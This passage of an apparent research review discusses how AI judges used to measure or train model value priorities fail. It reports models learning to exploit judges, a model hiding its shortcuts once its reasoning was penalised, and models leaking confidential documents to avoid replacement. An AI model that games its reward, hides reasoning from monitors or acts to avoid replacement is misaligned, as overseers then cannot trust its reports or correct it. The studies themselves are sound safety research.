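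A gold judge isn't needed when there is an answer key. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school maths problems. The only reward came from a judge that was given the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and classified the solution's final answer as right or wrong. Wang used eight judges in 12 pairings of judge and model.

The table shows the seven pairings with the smaller model, tested on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps. Initial discrimination is the chance, before training, that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

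| Judge | Initial discrimination | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

A researcher who measured progress by the Qwen 3B judge's verdicts would have reported a gain of 34 percentage points, even though accuracy had fallen by eight.

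The judge's error rates changed during training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. At that threshold, the Qwen 3B judge accepted 27% of the model's wrong answers at first and 86% later. Its J therefore fell from about 0.53 to at most 0.14, the value it would have had if it accepted every right answer. A Rogan-Gladen correction using the original error rates would have relied on rates that no longer applied.

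Wang measured the depth of each failure by how far the judge had moved from its initial rate of accepting wrong answers towards accepting all of them. Across the 12 pairings, this depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial discrimination, so judges that discriminated better at the start generally failed less severely. In the previous experiment, agreement did not predict the outcome. This may be because the judges in the first table were all fairly close together, while Wang's ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 in discrimination. Validation may be able to identify a judge that is too weak to train against, but not to choose between several good ones.

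With only twelve pairings, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and even this understates the uncertainty because the pairings share judges and models. The depth of failure also depended on which company made the judge. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Wang used one task and one training method, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, so the figures may not apply to the much larger models that now serve as judges.

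To test whether the judges caused the poor results, Wang repeated the training, rewarding correct answers instead of using a judge. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, a gain that no judge had reliably produced. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the method may be unable to teach the smaller model much, whatever the reward. But the smaller model still got 32% of the 200 problems right after 150 steps of this training, so its larger drops in accuracy under some judges probably did come from the judges' mistakes.

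Most of the answers that fooled the judges looked normal. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A validation set could easily include mistakes like this, but before training they might be too rare to have much effect on the judge's accuracy.

### Predicting which mistakes training will find

Lyu and colleagues tested their exposure rule on 14 kinds of answer that have no real mathematical content but that some judges mark as correct. The rule predicts that a model will first exploit the kind of bad reply with the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate.

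Only 19 of a small Qwen model's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 groups, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples of such answers in its fine-tuning data at different rates. They then recorded their predictions and trained the model against seven judges. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit at least one kind of answer. The rule correctly predicted which kind it exploited first in all 12. The judge's error rate alone predicted this in six runs, and the model's starting frequency alone in two.

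They then used the rule to predict the results of ten more runs. In four of these, they blocked one kind of bad answer to see which kind the model would exploit instead. The predictions were correct in three of those four runs and in all six of the others, which had only two kinds of planted answer.

The judges did well on the usual measures. The six that Lyu and colleagues checked on the model's own answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99, or a J of 0.86 to 0.98. In one comparison of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate judge (0.979) in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one (0.933) in only one of three. The more accurate judge made fewer mistakes on ordinary answers but accepted some empty answers far more often.

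The rule predicts only the first weakness that a model exploits. In several runs, another kind of answer later took over because the judge accepted it even more often. The model exploited the judges only on hard problems, which it rarely solved, so an empty answer that the judge accepted was often the only one in its batch to earn a reward. If value training works in a similar way, researchers should look first at prompts on which the model seldom earns a high score without exploiting the judge.

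The experiment relied on planted bad answers, so its results do not show how often such failures arise in ordinary training. Without planted answers, the model did not exploit its judge within 300 steps.

### What it means when two judges diverge

Checklists of criteria are meant to make a judge's task more exact. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on checklists for medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Both judges scored the models on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The gold judge cost 20 times as much, so a developer might use it only for occasional checks.

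On the medical benchmark, both scores for the 8B model rose at first. The gold judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science benchmark, the gold judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues rely on the directions of the two scores rather than the size of the gap between them, because either judge could be too strict or too lenient. A fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make the gold judge's score fall while the training judge's score rises.

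The same holds for two-valued labels. If each judge's sensitivity and specificity stay constant and J is positive, the two judged shares must move in the same direction, apart from sampling error. If they move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates have changed.

This doesn't show which judge has changed, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could have varied as the model changed. They also looked at which criteria the training judge wrongly credited, and found that the model's replies had become more uniform and template-like, which supports their view that the model was exploiting the training judge.

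A judge's error rate can also change just because the mix of replies changes, as when model A's new version refused more politely. Two judges that differ in how well they recognise polite refusals could therefore diverge even if the model had never trained against either.

It is harder to interpret a result in which the training judge's score and the gold judge's score rise together. In the experiment with deceptive replies, both scores rose and both were wrong. So although divergence between the scores is good evidence of a problem, a rise in both is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

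Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. Late in training, this raised the 8B model's gold score by up to two points on the medical benchmark and seven on the science one, but it did not stop the decline. The training judge's score on the medical training task was about 98% with or without the change, so a developer looking only at that score would have missed the improvement.

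### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

Training can also change the evidence that a judge relies on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the report to a wider audience in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

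Over the run, the frequency of wording about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

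Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. A judge that found shortcuts only by reading the model's reasoning would report about 10% fewer shortcuts.

A value study could go wrong in the same way if its judge relies on the reasons a model gives. If training discourages a model from writing that the user has a right to decide, the judge may find less concern for autonomy even though the model gives the hiker the winter route as often as before.

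### Validating the judge on trained models

Few of these experiments concern values. Most measure general helpfulness, correct answers or the quality of expert advice. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, come closest to studying value priorities, and also checked their judge on replies from the models they trained.

The researchers trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters in three settings. In one, the model was a life coach to users with problems such as substance abuse. In another, a general chatbot advised users who were thinking of trying something harmful. In the third, the model answered political questions. The reward was Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of how satisfied the user would be. Half the simulated users wanted encouragement or agreement, so the model could please them at the expense of their welfare or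 of political balance.

A separate judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how far each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics, so a model couldn't get a good result merely by exploiting the judge that had trained it. The main measure was how much higher a model's scores were with users who wanted encouragement or agreement than with other users.

Larger models did less of this as life coaches (a rank correlation of −0.84 with model size), but more of it as general advisers (0.81) and on political questions (0.72). A model's behaviour before training was a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. In the life-coach role, three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed no difference between the two groups of users before training, but by the end the 4B model showed a larger difference than the two smallest Qwen models.

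To validate the separate judge, the three researchers rated 150 replies from all 11 models, 50 from each setting, without knowing the judge's score, which model wrote the reply or how long it had trained. The judge's alpha with the human ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for one human against the others, and the rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.82 respectively. However, in both advice settings the judge rated replies as less harmful on average than the humans did. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use its scores only to track relative changes during training, and warn readers not to treat them as a measure of how safe the replies are.

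This is a much better match between evidence and claim than a correlation measured on untrained models. But relative changes are accurate only if the judge's net error stays about the same throughout training. The published agreement figures can't confirm this because they combine replies from different models and stages of training, with fewer than 14 replies per model on average.

Nearly all of the 150 replies also went to users who wanted encouragement or agreement, while the main measure compares those users with the others. If the judge underrates harm in only one group, part of the measured difference between the groups comes from the judge. Eshuijs and colleagues also chose replies with a wide range of judge scores, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would.

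Eshuijs and colleagues checked the judge that supplied the reward only against another model, not against humans, and the two models agreed poorly. They also found that the judge gave higher scores to advice that asked the user questions. A rise in the trained model's score could therefore come partly from a friendlier style rather than from a change in how it weighed the user's wishes against their welfare.

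### What a rise in the judged share supports

Suppose a developer trains model A with the running example's judge as the reward, and the judged share of replies favouring harm avoidance rises from 64% to 97%. The rise supports the claim that training produced more replies that the judge labels as favouring harm avoidance. It supports a claim about model A's priority only if the judge's mistakes have not increased along with that share.

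In this example, a judged share of 97% means that the judge's error rates have almost certainly changed. The judge's original sensitivity was 90%, so even a model that always favoured harm avoidance would have had a judged share of only 90%. The validation set leaves that sensitivity uncertain by about five points, which is too little to explain 97%. The cause could be harmless, for example if the model now refuses so plainly that the judge never misses a refusal. Or the model may have learned to open with a safety statement and then give the route.

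A separate judge with different instructions could help distinguish these explanations. If its judged share barely changed, the researcher would know that at least one of the judges was faulty.

Wang's results suggest that a separate judge is more useful when the training judge is weak. A Llama judge was hardly fooled when it rescored wrong answers that had fooled the weakest of three Qwen judges, but it was somewhat fooled by answers that had fooled the two stronger ones.

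Human labeling is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on another model. Suppose coders label 200 random replies from before the training and 200 from after it, and find that harm avoidance prevailed in 60% of the earlier replies and 66% of the later ones. The estimated rise is six points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +15. The interval excludes the judge's rise of 33 points, but it includes zero, so the labels don't show that model A's priority changed at all. The coders would have to label about 1,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point rise, or fewer if both versions answered the same prompts.

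The judge can no longer reduce that work by much. If it labels 97% of the new replies as harm avoidance when the true share is 66%, its labels can correlate with the correct ones at no more than 0.25. Under the limit Dorner and colleagues proved, 200 human labels combined with the judge's would then be worth no more than about 213 human labels alone, compared with about 350 before training.

The human coders need clear instructions too, because a reply that misleads an AI judge may also mislead a person. Wang cites earlier work in which training made answers more convincing without making them more correct. For the avalanche prompt, coders should record whether the reply gives the hiker a usable winter route before they consider how cautious it sounds.

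## If every label were right, would we know the model's value priorities?

Correct labels alone wouldn't tell us the model's value priorities, because a claim about priorities also covers replies the model hasn't written yet. Suppose the judge labels every reply correctly, so its correlation with careful human coders is 1, and harm avoidance prevailed over autonomy in 60% of model A's 1,000 replies. Whether model A puts harm avoidance above autonomy still depends on which prompts the researcher chose, how they worded them and what form the answers took. It also depends on whether model A's choices follow a single ordering of values.

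More human labels can show that the judge is right about these 1,000 replies, but finding out whether model A behaves the same way elsewhere requires other prompts and other kinds of test.

### Which conflicts get into the set

Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts are about medicines and half about outdoor sports. Harm avoidance prevails in 90% of model A's replies about medicines and 30% of its replies about sports, or 60% overall. If only a fifth of the prompts were about medicines, the overall figure would be 42%, which would also be correct for that mix, and autonomy would come first.

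Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used a much broader mix in their stress test. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then turned each pair into a user request that put the two values in conflict, plus two versions that leaned strongly towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct. Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

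The requests cover many topics, but they are not a sample of what users ask. Random pairing gives rare conflicts as much weight as common ones. The models that wrote the requests also refused to write many of the dangerous ones, so serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented.

Claude 4 Opus first described a possible answer at each point of the 0–6 scale for each value in a request. A judge then scored the twelve real replies by matching them to these descriptions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report no human validation of these scores. They read cases where judges disagreed about compliance with OpenAI's rules, but that was a separate task. The scoring prompt also named the model that wrote each reply, so associations with that model's company could have affected the judge's scores.

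Even if every score were right, the way the study selected prompts would be a problem. Its findings about which values each company's models prioritise come only from requests on which the twelve models' scores for either value had a standard deviation of at least 1.5. Removing near-duplicates left 43,960 of these requests.

Selecting prompts on which models disagree exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose harm avoidance prevails in 60% of model A's replies and 55% of model B's. On 15% of the prompts it prevails only in A's reply, and on 10% only in B's. If a researcher keeps only the 25% of prompts on which the models differ, harm avoidance prevails in 60% of A's replies and 40% of B's, so the gap grows from five percentage points to 20.

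The findings about companies are also separate from the 0–6 scores. Claude 4 Opus listed the values that each model expressed distinctively compared with the other eleven, and the researchers counted how often each of 26 categories came up. If all twelve models put honesty first in every reply, it wouldn't be listed for any of them. The counts can support the claim that Claude models stand out for ethical responsibility, but they can't show that those models would choose it over a particular competing value.

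### One strength per value

The Bradley-Terry model, which ranks values by strengths inferred from their wins and losses, assumes that the difference between two strengths, θ, determines how often one value prevails over the other:

P(X prevails over Y) = e^θ(X) / (e^θ(X) + e^θ(Y))

Suppose e^θ is 4 for harm avoidance, 2 for honesty and 1 for autonomy. Harm avoidance then prevails over honesty in 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%, of conflicts, and over autonomy in 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. The table compares a model that behaves this way with one whose choices form a cycle:

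| Conflict | Choices that fit | Choices in a cycle | Best fit to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance over honesty | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Honesty over autonomy | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Harm avoidance over autonomy | 80% | 33% | 50% |

In the cycle, harm avoidance usually prevails over honesty, honesty over autonomy, and autonomy over harm avoidance. No set of strengths can represent this because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, the formula must rank value A above value C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C. With equally many prompts for each pair, every value wins half its conflicts, so the fitted strengths are equal. A researcher who looked only at the strengths would conclude that the model had no priorities, even though it has a clear one in every pair.

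A poor fit doesn't always mean a cycle. If harm avoidance prevailed over autonomy in 67% of conflicts instead of 80%, the three values would still have a clear order, but no set of strengths would match all three percentages. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) divides the choices into a part that strengths can explain and a cyclic part. An actual cycle appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the part that strengths can explain.

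### Predicting held-out conflicts

In the LessWrong post *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a researcher who posts as Tim re-analysed the stress-test data. He treated each of the 43,960 requests as a contest between its two values and ranked 3,302 values separately for each evaluated model. The fit included a term for requests worded to favour one of the two values.

To check the rankings, Tim repeatedly fitted them to a random 90% of the requests and predicted the winners in the other 10%. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini.

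These figures seem to show that Grok-4 has firm priorities and o4-mini has weak or inconsistent ones. But even with perfect labels, accuracy could be low for several other reasons:

- The model's priorities may be consistent but mild. If one value prevails over another in 62% of conflicts, no ranking can predict the winner more than 62% of the time.
- The model may respond more to which way a request leans than to the values in it.
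- Its priorities may differ between topics, so that one overall ranking fits none of them well.
- The strengths may be imprecise, since each value appears in only about 27 contests on average.

We can also learn little about cycles from the data, because the 3,302 values form about 5.4 million possible pairs and the 43,960 contests can cover at most 0.8% of them.

Labelling errors lower this accuracy in the same way as real inconsistency. Suppose a ranking predicts a share a of the true winners, and the judge names the wrong winner at random in a share e of contests. The measured accuracy is then:

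a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

With a at 0.881 and e at 0.34, this comes to 0.62. So o4-mini could be as predictable as Grok-4 if the judge mislabeled about a third of o4-mini's contests. Such a high error rate seems unlikely, but without human labels we can't tell how much of the gap comes from judge errors at a lower rate.

Errors can also raise the accuracy. If the judge consistently overrates caution, the fitted ranking will put caution too high and then correctly predict the judge's labels in the held-out contests, which contain the same error. The 88.1% therefore shows that the judge's scores for Grok-4 are predictable, but consistent mistakes may be part of the reason. A researcher could check this by having people label a random sample of held-out contests. If the ranking predicted the human labels better than it predicted the judge's, random labelling errors had probably lowered the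 original figure, and if it predicted them worse, consistent errors had probably raised it.

### Longer conversations and refusals

Tim also tested whether the rankings carried over from single replies to longer conversations. He used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model talks to another and a grader scores the conversation. He tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-4) on twenty pairs of values, with four conversations for each pair. Within each model, the value with the higher strength got the higher score more often than expected by chance, though the result was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini.

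The size of the gap between two strengths probably explains much of that difference. Grok-4's strengths for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" were 7.1 apart, so the formula predicts that dramatic craft will prevail 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini the gap was 1.7, which gives 85%. Tim had chosen models with predictable rankings and pairs with large gaps, so the test shows that some strong priorities carry over, but not that the middle of a ranking does. When he compared one model's priorities with another's, the rankings were predictive for only some pairs of models.

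The rankings did not help predict refusals. Tim wrote borderline requests, then rewrote them to include values that a model ranked highly, expecting it to refuse less often. Refusal rates didn't fall for any of the four models, except for Grok-4 on a set of requests that Claude had generated. That result had a p-value of 0.02 and was one of several comparisons, so it could be chance.

Tim suggests that training may have given models something like fixed rules about refusals, which override their other priorities. The test may also have been weak. In one case, the user asked for reasons why women are terrible drivers. To appeal to "academic excellence", the rewritten version added that the user had just taken a calculus exam. Refusing that request doesn't harm academic excellence, so a model that prioritized academic excellence would have no more reason to comply.

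### Choices that need no judge

If a model picks one of two stated options, researchers can read its choice directly, so a judge's errors can't explain any inconsistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The researchers used six levels of severity and showed every pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

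In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely choices were consistent with one ranking of the seven principles. Random choices would be consistent with a ranking only about 0.2% of the time (7! / 2²¹). But the model followed the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of several rankings could explain only 13 sets.

Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the result in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. Many researchers reduce this problem by averaging over both orders.

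When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. These averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets, so the researchers regard them as an artefact of averaging. Alternatively, each set may contain the same underlying ranking plus some error, which averaging removes. That would also explain why the four models' rankings were so similar. Under either explanation, an average ranking may not predict what a model will choose in a particular set. The models also answered without reasoning first, which might have made them less consistent.

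In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether random error around one ranking could explain such inconsistencies. Seven open-weight models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four tasks, including dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices were more inconsistent than independent random error around one ranking would produce. The result held when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

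Chawla and colleagues propose that a model uses several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose model A uses these three equally often:

1. Harm avoidance, honesty, autonomy
2. Honesty, autonomy, harm avoidance
3. Autonomy, harm avoidance, honesty

Harm avoidance then comes above honesty in two of the three rankings, honesty above autonomy in two, and autonomy above harm avoidance in two. This produces the cycle in the earlier table. If the topic determines which ranking model A uses, the model has consistent priorities within each topic but no consistent ranking across all topics.

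In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, the mixture for GPT-OSS 20B was equivalent to about four equally common rankings, while one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B. But several rankings do not always indicate several sets of values. For four of the seven models, it also took more than one ranking to describe their choices about the populations of US cities, which have a single correct order. One model placed Denver third in some of its rankings and 41st in another. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular cities. Confusion could also explain some of the apparent variety in moral choices.

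### Abstract statements and concrete conflicts

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested whether ten models showed the same priorities in a questionnaire as in concrete conflicts. In the questionnaire, they asked each model how similar it was to people described in general terms, such as someone who thinks everyone should have equal opportunities. In the conflicts, they asked for advice about a specific situation, such as whether an athlete about to break a world record should stop to help a rival who has collapsed.

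The researchers measured each value relative to the model's average for all ten. The table shows the largest changes between the questionnaire and the conflicts, on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Value | Average change | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (care for people close to you) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
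| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (concern for all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Averaged over the ten values, 7.8 of the ten models changed in the more common direction. If each model had been equally likely to change in either direction, the average would have been about 6.2.

The strength of the opposing values can't fully explain why some values rose in the conflicts and others fell. Tradition and conformity faced the same three opposing values, yet tradition rose while conformity fell. Benevolence and universalism also shared their opponents and moved in opposite directions. The particular situations may still have affected the results, since each pair of values had only three basic scenarios, with five versions of each. If the share of replies favouring a value varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average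 over three scenarios would have a standard error of about 12 points, however many versions the researchers wrote.

Assigning the model a role changed its answers much more. The researchers asked each model to advise as someone on one side of the conflict, as someone on the other, and with no role. The scores for the targeted value followed the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, and the two roles differed by an average of 2.46 points. This shows that a system prompt can easily change which value prevails. The result is weaker evidence that models lack priorities of their own, because a model can argue for an assigned side whatever it would do by default.

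Some values were harder to shift. When asked to discuss criticisms of a value, all ten models still gave self-direction and universalism a neutral or positive assessment on average, while six other values received negative ones.

### The same conflict from one token to a mailbox

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, kept the conflict fixed and changed the form of the test. In each conflict, the model could protect a goal only by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential documents to avoid replacement. They used one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and presented 94 conflicts in several forms:

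| Form of the test | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| A scenario, answered with one token | 37.5% |
| The same scenario, answered with a sentence | 47.8% |
| The same scenario, answered with a tool call | 73.8% |
| A mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| A mailbox, with the harmful option left to infer | 25.4% |
| A mailbox, with the facts left to find as well | 2.8% |

The first three rows use the same scenario, but the model makes the harmful choice nearly twice as often when it responds with a tool call as when it answers in one token. A researcher would find the model almost evenly divided if it answered in sentences, but would find that it clearly put the goal first if it used tool calls.

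The 2.8% in the last row looks like a strong priority for avoiding harm. But in 84% of those runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused, often because it never got as far as the decision. In the runs where it did one or the other, it chose harm about one time in six. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore recommend splitting the rate into two parts:

harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

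An AI judge labelled the mailbox runs, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 25 of 30 runs. Thirty runs are too few to check a rate as low as 2.8%, but even with perfect labels, it would be just as unclear what the low rate means.

How often the model chose harm varied with the form of the prompt, but the ranking of the conflicts was more stable. Jaipersaud and Creager compared the model's one-token answers in scenarios with its one-token answers to prompts that stated the same conflict in a few lines. The two forms ranked the 94 conflicts similarly, with a correlation of 0.69, but the scenarios moved nearly all the answers towards refusal. By their fitted line, if the model would choose harm 99.9% of the time in the short form of a conflict, it would choose harm close to 50% of the time in the scenario.

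Some forms of the test did agree closely. When the model gave a one-token answer to the short prompt and then had to act on it, it took the harmful action after 98% of harmful answers and 3% of refusals. These figures come from one older model, so the rates and their stability may differ in newer models.

### Stable priorities or priorities that depend on context?

One interpretation is that models have stable priorities and each test measures them with some noise. This would explain why Tim's rankings predict most of Grok-4's held-out contests and why Wasson and colleagues' averages converge. It also fits *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which found that rewording the prompt moderately changed the values models reported but barely changed their decisions in scenarios. When Jaipersaud and Creager asked their model directly which of two goals would be worse to lose, a single scale matched its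 choices for 99% of pairs, though the goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths.

The other interpretation is that a model's priorities depend on context, so it has one ordering for a questionnaire and another for a decision with consequences. This explains why most models' values change in the same direction between the questionnaire and the conflicts, which random noise would not produce. It also explains the effect of tool calls and the inconsistencies that Chawla and colleagues found even with fixed wording. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise found that adding a situation to the prompt systematically changed the values models expressed.

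*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had models rank 50 outcomes in five contexts. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank in at least one context, and the amount of money that models treated as equal to a human life could nearly double between contexts. The most likely explanation is that models have a roughly stable ordering. Outcomes they value very differently rarely change places, while the order of closely matched ones depends on the context. Most value-conflict prompts are about closely matched values, so context probably matters more for them than you would expect from the 0.96 correlation.

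Testing new prompts from the same contexts would help distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose harm avoidance prevails in 65% of model A's replies about medicines and 55% of its replies about sports. If the difference is noise, it should mostly disappear with new prompts. If the model's priorities vary by topic, the difference should recur, and a separate ranking for each topic should predict new choices better than one overall ranking. With perfect labels, a researcher would need about 370 new prompts per topic to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

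With a real judge, a recurring difference could also come from the judge making more errors on some topics than on others, as it can with pairs of values. The researcher would need human labels from each topic to rule this out.
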